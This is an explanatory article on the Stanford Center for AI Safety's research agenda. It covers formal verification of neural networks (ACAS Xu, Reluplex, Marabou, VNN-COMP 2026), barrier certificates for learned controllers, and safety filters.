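# The Stanford Center for AI Safety white paper and its research agenda

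## The white paper, its authors and what it asks for

The Stanford Center for AI Safety is a research center in the university's School of Engineering. Its members develop methods for checking that machine learning systems are safe enough to use where a mistake can kill someone, as in aircraft, cars and robots that work near people. Chip designers and some software engineers use mathematical techniques called formal methods to prove that a design meets its requirements, and much of the center's work applies these techniques to programs that learn from data. The Center for AI Safety, which published a widely signed statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, is a separate San Francisco nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded in 2022.

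### The document and the people behind it

The center has published a white paper. A copy of its home page from 20 March 2026, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Stanford Center for AI Safety* entry, has a link labeled "Read Our White Paper" to a PDF on the center's site. The paper's text, exact title and date do not appear in public searches, so the center's membership brochure is the best available statement of the early agenda.

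The computer scientist David Dill is the only certain author. Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Executive Overview* (2026), a prospectus for companies dated 5 February, lists him as a co-author of the "SAFE whitepaper". SAFE is the center's short name, which also appears on the events page of Stanford's *Center of AI Safety (SAFE)*. Dill's early colleagues at the center are plausible co-authors, but the prospectus doesn't list any of them as one.

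The Stanford Center for AI Safety's brochure, *Affiliates Program*, is also undated. It lists four professors. Clark Barrett works on automated reasoning and on verifying software and hardware, and Dill on the theory of formal verification and its use in system design. Mykel Kochenderfer, of the aeronautics department, studies decision making under uncertainty. Dorsa Sadigh designs algorithms for robots and vehicles that interact with people. The brochure gives Anthony Corso, then the executive director, as the contact, but an e-mail link in the file still leads to Steve Eglash, who by 2019 was director of research at another Stanford institute. So the wording may well date from the center's first years, though the surviving file is a later edition.

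*Timeline of AI safety*, a wiki chronology, dates the center's launch to 2018. Its compilers found no launch announcement and relied on the oldest archived snapshot of the center's website, from 25 October 2018, which shows only that the center had launched by then. In March 2019, Stanford named the center as a partner when it launched its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), a much larger body with a broader purpose.

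Companies pay for part of the research. Under the brochure's terms, an associate member contributed $100,000 a year and a core member $300,000, normally for at least three years. In return, a core member could help define a flagship project and sit on the board of advisors. By 2026 there were three tiers, at $50,000, $150,000 and $300,000. The Stanford Center for AI Safety prospectus names Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, and the consultancy Accenture as core members. Other sponsors include Ford, Siemens and IBM, the federal agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), and two funders with a long-standing interest in catastrophic risk, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. Firms that want to sell autonomous machines therefore have some say in what the center studies. University rules limit that influence. Professors remain free to choose their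 topics, and the center shares the results of member-funded research with the public.

### The problem, in one case

The problem, according to the brochure, is that "it is very hard for humans to reason about machine-learned systems", even though engineers understand the training algorithms quite well.

The way networks are trained explains how both halves of that statement fit together. The algorithm shows a neural network an example, measures the error in its answer, slightly adjusts each of the network's internal numbers (its weights) to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. A programmer can write this procedure in a page of code, and mathematicians can prove theorems about it. The result is a list of thousands of weights, or billions in large models. An engineer can point to the line of ordinary software that makes an aircraft turn right, but no single weight in a trained network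 has that job, and reading all of them does not help.

Kochenderfer worked on aircraft collision avoidance at MIT Lincoln Laboratory before he joined the Stanford faculty in 2013, according to the biography in Stanford HAI's *HAI Monthly Community Building Reception*. His research contributed to what became the international standard, according to the program of Stanford Center for AI Safety's *SAFE Annual Meeting 2026* (2026). Stanford HAI's *Progress Toward Safe and Reliable AI* (2019) describes an example from this field, a neural network that researchers fitted to an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The aircraft carrying the system is called Ownship, and the other aircraft is called Intruder. The network takes in a description of the encounter and puts out an advisory, such as "strong right", "weak left" or "clear of conflict", which means keep to the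 present course.

The network is a *learned component*, a part of a system whose behavior comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Testing cannot cover every encounter the network might face. Suppose five numbers describe an encounter: the distance between the aircraft, the direction to Intruder, Intruder's heading, and the two speeds. Trying a hundred values for each number would mean testing 100⁵, or ten billion, encounters. A computer might get through them all, but every encounter that falls between the chosen values would remain untested.

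A proof can cover the gaps, provided that someone first states exactly what to prove. Such a statement is a *formal specification*, a requirement in mathematical form that is either true or false of the system. One requirement in the ACAS Xu case was that the network should advise a strong right turn when Intruder approaches from the left. To make this formal, engineers have to replace "approaches from the left" with definite ranges of angle, distance and speed. Call the set of all encounters within those ranges R, and write f(x) for the advisory that the network gives in encounter x. The specification then reads:

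for every x in R, f(x) = strong right.

*Formal verification* means either proving that the system meets its specification for every input the specification covers, or finding a *counterexample*, an input for which it does not. Here a counterexample would be one encounter, with all its numbers filled in, in which Intruder comes from the left and the network advises something other than strong right. An engineer can replay a counterexample in a simulator to see what went wrong. Barrett, Dill, Kochenderfer and two colleagues used an algorithm called Reluplex to prove that the network meets the strong-right requirement and to find a counterexample to another requirement.

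However, a proof of this sort covers only a single advisory. Ownship then turns, Intruder may turn too, and the network receives new inputs that depend partly on its last advisory. Engineers call the controller, the vehicle it steers and the surroundings a *closed loop*, because each affects what the others do next. Every advisory in a series can meet the requirements for single advisories and the aircraft can still collide, for instance if both keep turning toward the same side. To rule that out, engineers also need a model of how both aircraft move, and the proof then depends on how accurate that model is.

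### Three strands and nine topics

The brochure divides the research into three strands with nine topics between them. The right-hand column below applies each topic to the collision-avoidance network.

| Strand | Topic | In the collision-avoidance case |
|---|---|---|
| Formal techniques | Formal specifications | Turn "stay clear of other aircraft" into statements about distances, angles and advisories |
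| | Verification | Prove such a statement for every encounter it covers, or find a counterexample |
| | Adversarial robustness | Work out how small an error in the sensor readings can change the advice |
| | Automatic test-case generation | Have a program search for the encounters most worth simulating |
| Learning and control | Safe exploration and learning for better perception | Let the system improve with experience without flying into danger to gain it |
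| | Safe planning and control | Choose a whole sequence of turns that keeps the aircraft apart |
| Transparency | Fairness | No real counterpart; loans and hiring are the usual cases |
| | Explainable and accountable AI | Show which inputs or training data led to an advisory |
| | Diagnosis and repair | Trace bad advice to its cause and correct the network |

The first four of the nine topics cover formal techniques, which is unsurprising because two of the four professors were verification specialists. The other three formal topics depend on the first, because verification has to start from a specification. Specifications can be written for ACAS Xu, where two angles are enough to define "from the left". Nobody has a comparable formula for which camera images contain a pedestrian, and a car that had one would not need a learned component to detect pedestrians.

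The learning and control strand deals with systems that act, often among people who react to them. Stanford HAI gives the example of an autonomous car changing lanes on a crowded highway. The car edges toward the next lane and completes the move if the driver behind slows down to make room. If the driver speeds up instead, the car returns to its lane and tries again later. Its planner therefore has to account for how the driver responds to the car's own movements. Research in this strand includes barrier certificates, which prove that a system never enters an unsafe state, and ways of learning people's preferences from their choices.

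Transparency is the most mixed of the strands, including both repair and fairness. Repair is closely related to verification. After the researchers found their counterexample in the collision-avoidance network, a different network corrected the fault. Fairness is further from aviation. The HAI article describes a well-known experiment on word embeddings, which represent each word as a point in space so that the step from "man" to "king" resembles the step from "woman" to "queen". In embeddings trained on Google News articles, the step from "he" to "doctor" likewise resembled the step from "she" to "nurse". The researchers reduced the bias by removing the he–she direction from words that are not gendered by definition, such as "receptionist", and leaving it in words like "queen".

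A second fairness problem is that ordinary training minimizes average error, which a small group hardly affects. Suppose a model errs on 5% of cases from a group making up 90% of users and on 40% of cases from the remaining 10%. Its average error is 8.5%. A second model with error rates of 8% and 15% is much better for the small group, but its average error is 8.7%, so ordinary training favors the first. The problem can grow over time if poorly served users leave and their share of the next round of data shrinks. Tatsunori Hashimoto and his Stanford colleagues proposed minimizing the worst-case error over possible groups instead, by giving more weight to examples with high error. Their method doesn't need records of who belongs to which group, so it can be used when privacy or cost prevents collecting them.

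This is still some way from a specification in the aviation sense. Training against the worst case tends to protect small groups, but it does not determine how large a difference between groups is acceptable. People have to set that limit before a verifier can check whether a system meets it.

### Related agendas

Sadigh had already helped write a similar agenda. "Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence", by Sanjit Seshia, Sadigh and Shankar Sastry, first appeared in July 2016 in response to a call for white papers for a workshop on AI safety and control, and they revised it in 2017 and 2020. Its main example is a partly self-driving car. Any verification problem needs three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry argue that for AI, good versions of these inputs are hard to produce, even before the computation starts.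 They set out five challenges: modeling the environment, specifying requirements, modeling systems that learn, building tools that can handle the scale, and designing systems to be correct from the outset.

The two lists overlap on specification and verification. Stanford's has broader aims, since it includes fairness as a separate topic and the earlier paper's five challenges do not. The earlier paper is more explicit about the environment. None of the nine Stanford topics is about modeling the environment, although the collision-avoidance case shows how much depends on assumptions about what Intruder will do.

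Barrett and Seshia later co-authored a more ambitious proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). It keeps nearly the same ingredients (a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier) but aims for guarantees for highly autonomous and generally intelligent systems as well as for safety-critical machines. This is a large step, because a few numbers describe an encounter between two aircraft, while a general-purpose system would need a model of whatever part of the world its actions might affect.

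*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of an NSF workshop, draws on a wider group of researchers. The workshop's participants included the logician Moshe Vardi and the control theorist George Pappas, whose fields would fit the early Stanford agenda, as well as Mohit Bansal and Kai-Wei Chang, who work on language.

### What changed by 2026

The center grew in the same direction. A later edition of the Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Affiliates Program* keeps the three strands and nine topics but lists fifteen professors, including a legal scholar, a physician and a specialist in language processing. According to the center's *Our People*, Barrett and Kochenderfer now direct it with Grace Gao, who works on navigation, while Dill, now emeritus, and Sadigh are affiliated faculty.

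The February 2026 prospectus drops the three strands in favor of five research areas:

- autonomous and safety-critical systems
- verification, validation and assurance
- foundation model safety
- human-AI collaboration and oversight
- trustworthy AI, governance and policy

Foundation models are large models, such as those behind chatbots, that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The Stanford Center for AI Safety has not settled on a single list of research strands. Its home page keeps the three original strands and adds governance and human-AI interaction, but has no separate heading for foundation models. The prospectus repeats the brochure's statement of the problem word for word.

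The projects are closer to the original agenda than the new headings are. Of the four flagship projects on the Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Research* page, one trains vehicle controllers together with barrier certificates and another develops safe navigation with learned maps, both recognizably part of that agenda. A third looks for groups of images on which vision models disagree, and the fourth is a framework for assessing whether a company uses AI responsibly. At the center's annual meeting in October 2026, by contrast, five of the eight featured talks concerned language models, chatbot companions or AI agents. Anthropic's head of safeguards gave one of the five, and a Stanford student gave another on applying adaptive stress testing, a search for likely failures, to language models.

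## Stating a requirement and proving that a neural network meets it

### Requirements with and without a formula

Requirements for collision avoidance are fairly easy to formalize because each input to the network is a physical quantity. The ACAS Xu networks also had a reference to match, the lookup table they were trained to replace. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes this table, which maps sensor measurements to advisories and takes up more than 2 GB. Memory is scarce on certified aircraft hardware, so engineers trained 45 networks that together take up less than 3 MB.

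Nobody can yet write such a requirement for a pedestrian detector, whose inputs are pixel values, so Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the whole car instead. The requirement "keep a minimum distance from every object while moving" is simple to write as a formula and doesn't mention the detector. But a proof about the whole car needs a model of how a street scene turns into pixels, which raises the same difficulty again.

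Some researchers use a second neural network as that model. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on an annual contest between verification programs in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In one of the contest's test sets, a controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. An image-generating network produces these images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The requirement can then refer to four numbers instead of thousands of pixels. However, a proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may record others.

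Most work on image networks settles for a substitute, *local robustness*: the network's answer stays the same for all inputs within a stated distance of a given input. For an image x₀ and a distance δ, the specification reads:

for every x that differs from x₀ by at most δ in each pixel, f(x) = f(x₀).

An engineer can write this requirement without defining a pedestrian. It also addresses a known fault in neural networks, which is that an attacker can often make a network misclassify an image it had classified correctly by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice. Engineers call the altered image an *adversarial input*, and a proof of local robustness rules out any such input within δ of x₀.

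The substitute leaves out a good deal. A network that fails to detect the pedestrian in x₀ can still be robust there if it gives the same wrong answer throughout the region. A proof for one photograph doesn't carry over to the next. Pixel distance is also a poor measure of what matters on a road. A shadow, or one step by the pedestrian, changes many pixels by a large amount, so the new image falls outside the region. Some test sets use more realistic changes, but the changes are tiny. In one, an indoor camera moves about a hundredth of a millimeter.

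Making a network more robust also lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained specifically to make robustness provable. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, one such network classifies 83.5% of images correctly, and a verifier can prove it both correct and robust on 66.0% when each pixel may change by 2/255 of its range. For changes of 8/255, the figures for a network of the same design are 57.2% and 35.5%.

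### Turning the requirement into a search

A verifier looks for a case that breaks the requirement, so the first step is to negate it. If the requirement is that the advisory is "strong right" for every encounter in R, the negation is that some encounter in R produces a different advisory. The verifier writes the network as a list of equations and inequalities, adds the negated requirement, and searches for values that satisfy the whole list. Any such values are a counterexample. If the verifier proves that none exist, the requirement holds.

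Most of the network is easy to encode, because each unit multiplies the previous layer's outputs by fixed weights and adds them up. The function that each unit then applies to its sum is harder to encode. In many networks this function is *ReLU*, max(0, x), which is linear on either side of zero, so the encoding has two cases. Either the input is at least zero and the output equals it, or the input is at most zero and the output is zero.

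A network with two ReLUs is enough to show the method. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The requirement is y ≤ 1, so the verifier looks for an x in this range with y > 1. The quickest method is to calculate the range of possible values at each step of the network. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives a value between 0 and 1, and their sum is at most 2. This bound is correct, but it doesn't prove the requirement because it doesn't rule out values of y between 1 and 2. It is loose because the calculation allows both ReLUs to equal 1 at the same time, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

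Splitting on the sign of x settles the matter:

- If x ≥ 0, then ReLU(x) = x and ReLU(−x) = 0, so y = x ≤ 1.
- If x ≤ 0, then ReLU(x) = 0 and ReLU(−x) = −x, so y = −x ≤ 1.

Neither case allows y > 1, which proves the requirement.

Better bounds can sometimes make the split unnecessary. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Applying this bound to both units gives y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1. The x terms cancel because both bounds are expressed in terms of x, which the plain ranges are not. The fastest current verifiers compute linear bounds of this kind, but in deep networks the bounds get looser from layer to layer, and the verifiers still have to split.

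In the example, one split decides both ReLUs. In general, each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, so 300 of them allow up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is far too many to check. Solvers avoid checking nearly all of them. If a ReLU's input is bounded between 0.2 and 3, the ReLU always passes its input through, so the solver doesn't need to split it. Each split also narrows the ranges further along the network, which often decides more ReLUs. If the choices for 20 ReLUs contradict each other, the solver can discard every case that shares those choices, up to 2²⁸⁰ at once.

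### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Guy Katz, Barrett, Dill, Kyle Julian and Kochenderfer built Reluplex at Stanford by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. Simplex gives every variable a trial value and repeatedly corrects those that are out of bounds. Reluplex also temporarily allows mismatches between a ReLU's input and output, corrects them in the same way, and splits the problem into cases for a ReLU only after correcting it five times. After it had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the variables' bounds were often enough to determine whether every remaining ReLU was active or inactive.

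Each ACAS Xu network has five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLUs in six layers. Earlier dedicated tools had managed a single layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues tested ten requirements, including these:

| Requirement | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder far away and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold (low scores are best) | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
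| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time | – |
| Large vertical separation after a "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

A counterexample can reveal a fault in the specification rather than in the network. Another requirement was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advisory when Intruder is far away and slow, and 35 networks violated it. The researchers decided that this was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory, so the specification needed correcting.

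Reluplex could also prove local robustness, but the time it needed rose steeply with the distance δ. For one encounter, the proof took six seconds at δ = 0.01 and four hours at δ = 0.1. To prove robustness for all inputs at once, the solver must compare two copies of the network, and Katz and colleagues achieved that only for small networks.

They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick, because one only has to run the network on it. Finding one can be as hard as 3-SAT, a puzzle in which one must make each variable true or false so that every clause in a list contains at least one true term out of three. The proof turns the puzzle into a network. For a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, each equal to 0 or 1, a single ReLU computes

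1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The results for n clauses add up to n exactly when the chosen values solve the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle, and no known algorithm is. This is a statement about the worst case, however, and the aircraft networks have turned out to be far from it.

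### From Marabou to the 2026 competition

Marabou began as a rewrite of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a version whose new default procedure adds up the violations across all the ReLUs, tries to bring the total to zero, and recomputes bounds at every stage of the search. This version came second in the 2023 competition. Outside aviation, one group used Marabou to check Decima, a neural network that schedules jobs on shared computers, against the requirement that users cannot get an earlier slot by misstating the resources they need. The requirement held for the vast majority of the job profiles they examined and failed for some. Other researchers use Marabou to check barrier certificates and to compute explanations of a network's answers.

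Eleven teams entered the competition in 2026, up from the eight that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) counted in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, comes from a team led at the University of Illinois. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), either by producing a proof or by finding a valid counterexample.

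Three programs solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Reluplex had taken 110 hours on the far-away-Intruder requirement for 41 networks. PyRAT, a French verifier, proved it for all 45 in under three seconds each. Reluplex had run out of time on the rule against strong turns, but α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in under half a second. Some of the speedup comes from running on graphics processors, but most of the leading programs also use much better bounds.

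Results on other networks vary widely. The last column shows results for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that searches for counterexamples, then tries linear bounds, and never splits the problem into smaller ones.

| Test set | Parameters in each network | Problems | α,β-CROWN solved | SuperSimple solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% | 49.5% |
| Malware classification | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 150 | 100% | 99.3% |
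| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% | 16.5% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% | 0% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% | 0% |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The transformers are tiny, but they contain operations more complicated than ReLU, and the team that proposed them had removed the problems that simple methods could settle, as it did for CIFAR-100. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change, so a perfect score on them doesn't mean that verifiers can handle any network with 138 million parameters.

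SuperSimple's results help in choosing between exact methods and methods that rely on bounds alone. Exact methods keep splitting the problem until they have an answer or run out of time, while bounds-only methods finish quickly but may return "unknown". Across the main track, SuperSimple proved 544 requirements and α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Bounds alone were enough for nearly every malware problem, but for only 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu requirements that hold. It makes sense to try bounds first and run an exact search on whatever remains, which is roughly what the leading programs do internally.

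### When a proof is wrong

A proof about real numbers can fail on a computer that rounds them. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic was too slow. It measured its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations from the originals if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure increases confidence in the result but doesn't guarantee that it is correct.

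Even judging an answer is difficult. In the two-ReLU example, y reaches exactly 1 at x = 1. If a judge accepts inputs up to 0.0001 outside the permitted range, then x = 1.00005 counts as a counterexample to a requirement that the network meets. Earlier competitions allowed such a tolerance, so two programs could in principle give opposite answers and both be marked correct. In 2026 the organizers required the input to be exactly within the permitted range and kept a tolerance of 0.0001 only for the network's output.

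Some programs still gave wrong answers, or claimed a counterexample without supplying a valid one. The organizers recorded 94 such cases for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. The true counts may be higher, because a false proof is usually detected only when another program finds a counterexample. A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, but this perfect score deserves little weight. The proposers had removed almost every problem with a counterexample from that set, so it can't reveal false proofs, and ACT made ten errors elsewhere.

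A better safeguard is to have the verifier write out its proof. Marabou can produce a tree of cases in which each branch ends in an equation that cannot hold within the variables' bounds, and a separate program then checks the tree. This currently works with only some of Marabou's features. The competition's organizers hope to eventually require such proofs from every entrant.

Certificates would be especially useful for verifiers that AI has written. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. It solved 3,108 problems, and the organizers recorded no errors, even on a test set with deliberately hidden counterexamples, where α,β-CROWN made its one mistake. This is a strong record, but whether people or AI wrote a verifier, users of a safety-critical system should not have to rely on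 its record if they can check each proof.

### Verifying language systems

The competition's language problems concern small classifiers that could screen messages before they reach a chatbot. One recognizes when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and another recognizes medical queries. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which are the coordinates of a point. Researchers generate rewordings of a sentence, find the smallest box that contains all their points, and use the verifier to try to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

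The classifiers have about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 requirements and finding counterexamples to the other 662. The counterexamples are hard to interpret because a point in the box may not correspond to any sentence a person could write. The proofs may not cover rewordings that nobody generated, since these can fall outside the box, and they do not cover the large model that produces the numbers. Work on verifying such models is at an earlier stage. Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT* (2026), in which NeuralSAT's developers work toward a method of bounding the values inside large GPT models.

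### How far guarantees can reach

An exact search of a single pass through a ReLU network eventually finishes because there are finitely many cases to check. A closed loop, however, can go on indefinitely. A linear hybrid system switches between simple linear rules of motion, much as an aircraft does when its advisory changes. Whether such a system can ever reach a given state is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question correctly in every case. An online aggregator credits this point to the Stanford white paper, but Seshia and colleagues had made it by 2017, before the center's launch. They suggest either finding restricted classes of problem that are still realistic or accepting methods that sometimes fail to give a reliable answer.

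This bears on the more ambitious program that Dalrymple and colleagues propose in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that tests alone cannot give enough assurance for highly capable systems. They want a guarantee that holds relative to a model of the world and that can be quantitative, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

Critics reply that a proof applies only to a mathematical model of the world, and nobody has equations that accurately describe a city street, let alone a human body. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, one would have to predict what a virus built from it does inside a person, and also measure that person's initial state in enough detail to make the prediction. Self-driving cars don't come with proofs that they will never crash, although such a proof would be very valuable to their makers.

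Defenders answer that this criticism attacks a stronger claim than the program needs. A DNA synthesizer could come with a proof that it will never make any sequence on a list of known pathogens, and that proof would require a model of the machine but not of the body. This is a fair reply for harms that people can list in advance, but it does not help with unlisted pathogens, and unfamiliar dangers are a large part of the worry about highly capable AI.

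Results so far support the critics' point about scale. One test set in the 2026 competition concerns the stability of a controller for a small four-rotor drone. The world model is itself a neural network, trained to imitate the drone's motion in two dimensions, and the whole problem has 275 parameters. Two programs solved all 80 problems in the set. Their proofs apply to the world model, and only measurements of a real drone can show how closely the model matches it.

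## Building controllers that stay safe and learn what people want

Two aircraft can collide even if every advisory meets its requirement, so engineers also need a proof about the closed loop. One way to get it is to unroll the loop by chaining together a copy of the network and a copy of the equations of motion for each time step, and then verify the whole chain.

The chain soon becomes too long. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) studied a simulated spacecraft that needs at least 50 steps on average to dock. Over 50 steps, even a small controller with 40 ReLUs would produce a chain with 2,000 ReLUs, and they doubted that current verifiers could handle it. A proof covering 50 steps would also not show that the spacecraft stays safe on the 51st.

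### Barrier certificates

A *barrier certificate* replaces the chain with a question about a single step. It is a function B that gives each state of the system a number and meets three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every state x in which the system may start.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
3. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x') ≤ 0 for every state x' that can come next.

The first condition ensures that the system starts on the safe side of the barrier, and the second ensures that this side contains no unsafe states. The third ensures that every step from the safe side ends on the safe side, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

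Suppose x is a vehicle's distance from the center of its lane, with negative numbers for the left side. At each step the controller halves the distance and a gust of wind adds w:

x' = 0.5x + w, with |w| ≤ 0.2.

The vehicle is unsafe when |x| > 1, and it starts somewhere with |x| ≤ 0.4. Take B(x) = |x| − 0.4, which is at most zero at every starting point and above 0.6 at every unsafe one. For the third condition, the worst case is a vehicle at 0.4 with the strongest gust pushing it away from zero. It moves to 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.4, so the vehicle can never leave the set |x| ≤ 0.4.

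If gusts can reach 0.6, no certificate can guarantee safety, because the vehicle can leave its lane. A steady wind of that strength takes it from 0 to 0.6, then 0.9, then 1.05, which is already unsafe, and its position approaches 1.2. For gusts between 0.2 and 0.5, the first certificate fails but B(x) = |x| − 1 still works, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1. Some certificates therefore remain valid with much more error in the model than others, but all of them depend on a limit for the wind that someone has to measure or assume.

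### Training a controller together with its proof

A suitable B is hard to guess when the motion is more complicated, so researchers train a neural network to represent it. Mandal and colleagues, including Barrett and several students at the center, train this network together with the controller. The controller first learns by *reinforcement learning*, in which it tries actions and adjusts toward those that earn a higher score from the *reward function*.

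Their certificates also prove that the spacecraft arrives. They are based on Lyapunov functions, which control theorists use to show that a system settles down, as a ball in a bowl loses energy until it rests at the bottom. The certificate V must be at most β at every starting state and at least α, a larger number, at every unsafe state. From any state outside the goal where V is at most β, the next step must lower V by at least a fixed amount ε. V has a lower limit and cannot keep falling forever, so the craft must reach the goal. V also stays below α on the way, so the craft never enters an unsafe state. The proof limits how long this takes only very loosely, because the researchers set ε to one ten-millionth, and a fall in V from 1 to −10 could therefore take 110 million steps.

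Training on random states is not enough. As the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains, ordinary machine learning tolerates some errors on test data, while a proof has to hold everywhere. Mandal and colleagues therefore use a loop:

1. Adjust the controller and the certificate until no training point violates the conditions.
2. Have the Marabou verifier search the whole range of states for a violation.
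3. If it finds one, add points near that counterexample to the training data and return to the first step.

The loop ends when Marabou proves that no violation exists, or after 12 hours.

The task was to steer a 12-kilogram spacecraft to dock with another, moving in two dimensions with thrusters that produce up to one newton in each direction. The speed limit is 0.2 meters per second at the dock and rises slightly with distance. Before adding certificates, the researchers simulated 4,000 runs for each of several neural network controllers. Docking was easy to learn, but larger networks were not reliably safer. A network with two layers of 32 units docked every time but obeyed the speed limit in only 5% of runs. One with two layers of 64 units did both in every run, while one with two layers of 200 units broke the limit in 8% of runs.

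For the proofs, the researchers chose a controller with two layers of 20 units and a certificate with two layers of 30. A standard certificate succeeded in one of 25 attempts. They then used a rule to fix the certificate's value, V, at the goal and in unsafe states, so the network had to learn only the values in between. This worked for small starting areas. For larger ones, they built a chain of controllers, where each new controller only has to bring the craft into the area that the previous certificate already covers.

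| Side of starting square | Certificates in chain | Successful runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 1 | 5 of 5 | 1.9 hours |
| 6 m | 1 | 2 of 5 | 1.8 hours |
| 6 m | 2 | 5 of 5 | 2.6 hours |
| 8 m | 1 | 0 of 5 | – |
| 14 m | 3 | 5 of 5 | 2.8 hours |
| 22 m | 5 | 5 of 5 | 7.7 hours |

The success rates for chains slightly overstate how often the method works, because they count only the last stage. The 22-meter chain begins with the 6-meter certificate, which succeeded in two runs out of five. But a failed run wastes only computing time, since it ends without a certificate and nobody would mistake the controller for a proven one.

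Scale is the more serious limit. In the original version of the task, the craft starts up to 150 meters away, and the 22-meter square covers less than 1% of the area within that distance. A companion paper, *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Newell and colleagues, 2024), simplifies the problem to make proofs possible. Its experiments cut the starting radius to 5 meters and the width of each hidden layer from 256 units to 20. The team also tried several methods that calculate an overestimate of everywhere the craft could go, but all of them failed.

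More recent test problems are still small. Those in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) include a car described by four numbers and an aircraft described by six. According to *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026), most methods that learn a controller and a certificate together assume that the engineer knows the system's equations completely and rely on solvers that slow down sharply as networks get deeper.

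Two other papers from 2026 address these weaknesses. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) train certificates on whole sets of states instead of single points. The training error covers every state in the sets, so an error of zero proves the certificate is valid and no separate verification step is needed. They report that the method scales well with the number of state variables.

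In *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, Wang, Wu and Singh (2026) address errors in the equations of motion. On the docking task and a balancing pendulum, they trained certificates that remain valid when the real motion differs from the model by a limited amount. The best certificate tolerated 4.6 times as much deviation as the baseline. This resembles the step from |x| − 0.4 to |x| − 1 in the lane example.

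### Safety filters and safe exploration

A *safety filter* makes it unnecessary to prove anything about the learned controller. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) describes it as a monitor that checks each action before the system carries it out and changes the action if it could lead to a safety violation later. The paper's example is a car driving fast toward stopped traffic. Accelerating does not cause a collision at once, but a moment later even full braking may be too late, so the filter has to step in while braking can still prevent a collision.

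In the lane example, let a learned controller add a steering command u:

x' = 0.5x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.2.

From anywhere in the lane, u = 0 is safe, because the vehicle then moves to 0.7 at most. The filter therefore only has to keep the next position inside the lane, which requires |0.5x + u| ≤ 0.8. If the vehicle is at 0.8 and the controller proposes u = 0.3, the sum is 0.7 and the filter leaves the command unchanged. If the controller proposes u = 0.6, the sum is 1.0, and the filter reduces the command to 0.4.

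With a filter, the controller can be a network of any size, and engineers can retrain it without repeating the proof. This is a big advantage over certificates, which have so far worked only for very small controllers. But a filter doesn't show that the vehicle will reach its destination, since a car that never moves would pass every check. The filter also needs a safe fallback for every state it allows and, like a certificate, a correct limit on how large the disturbance can be.

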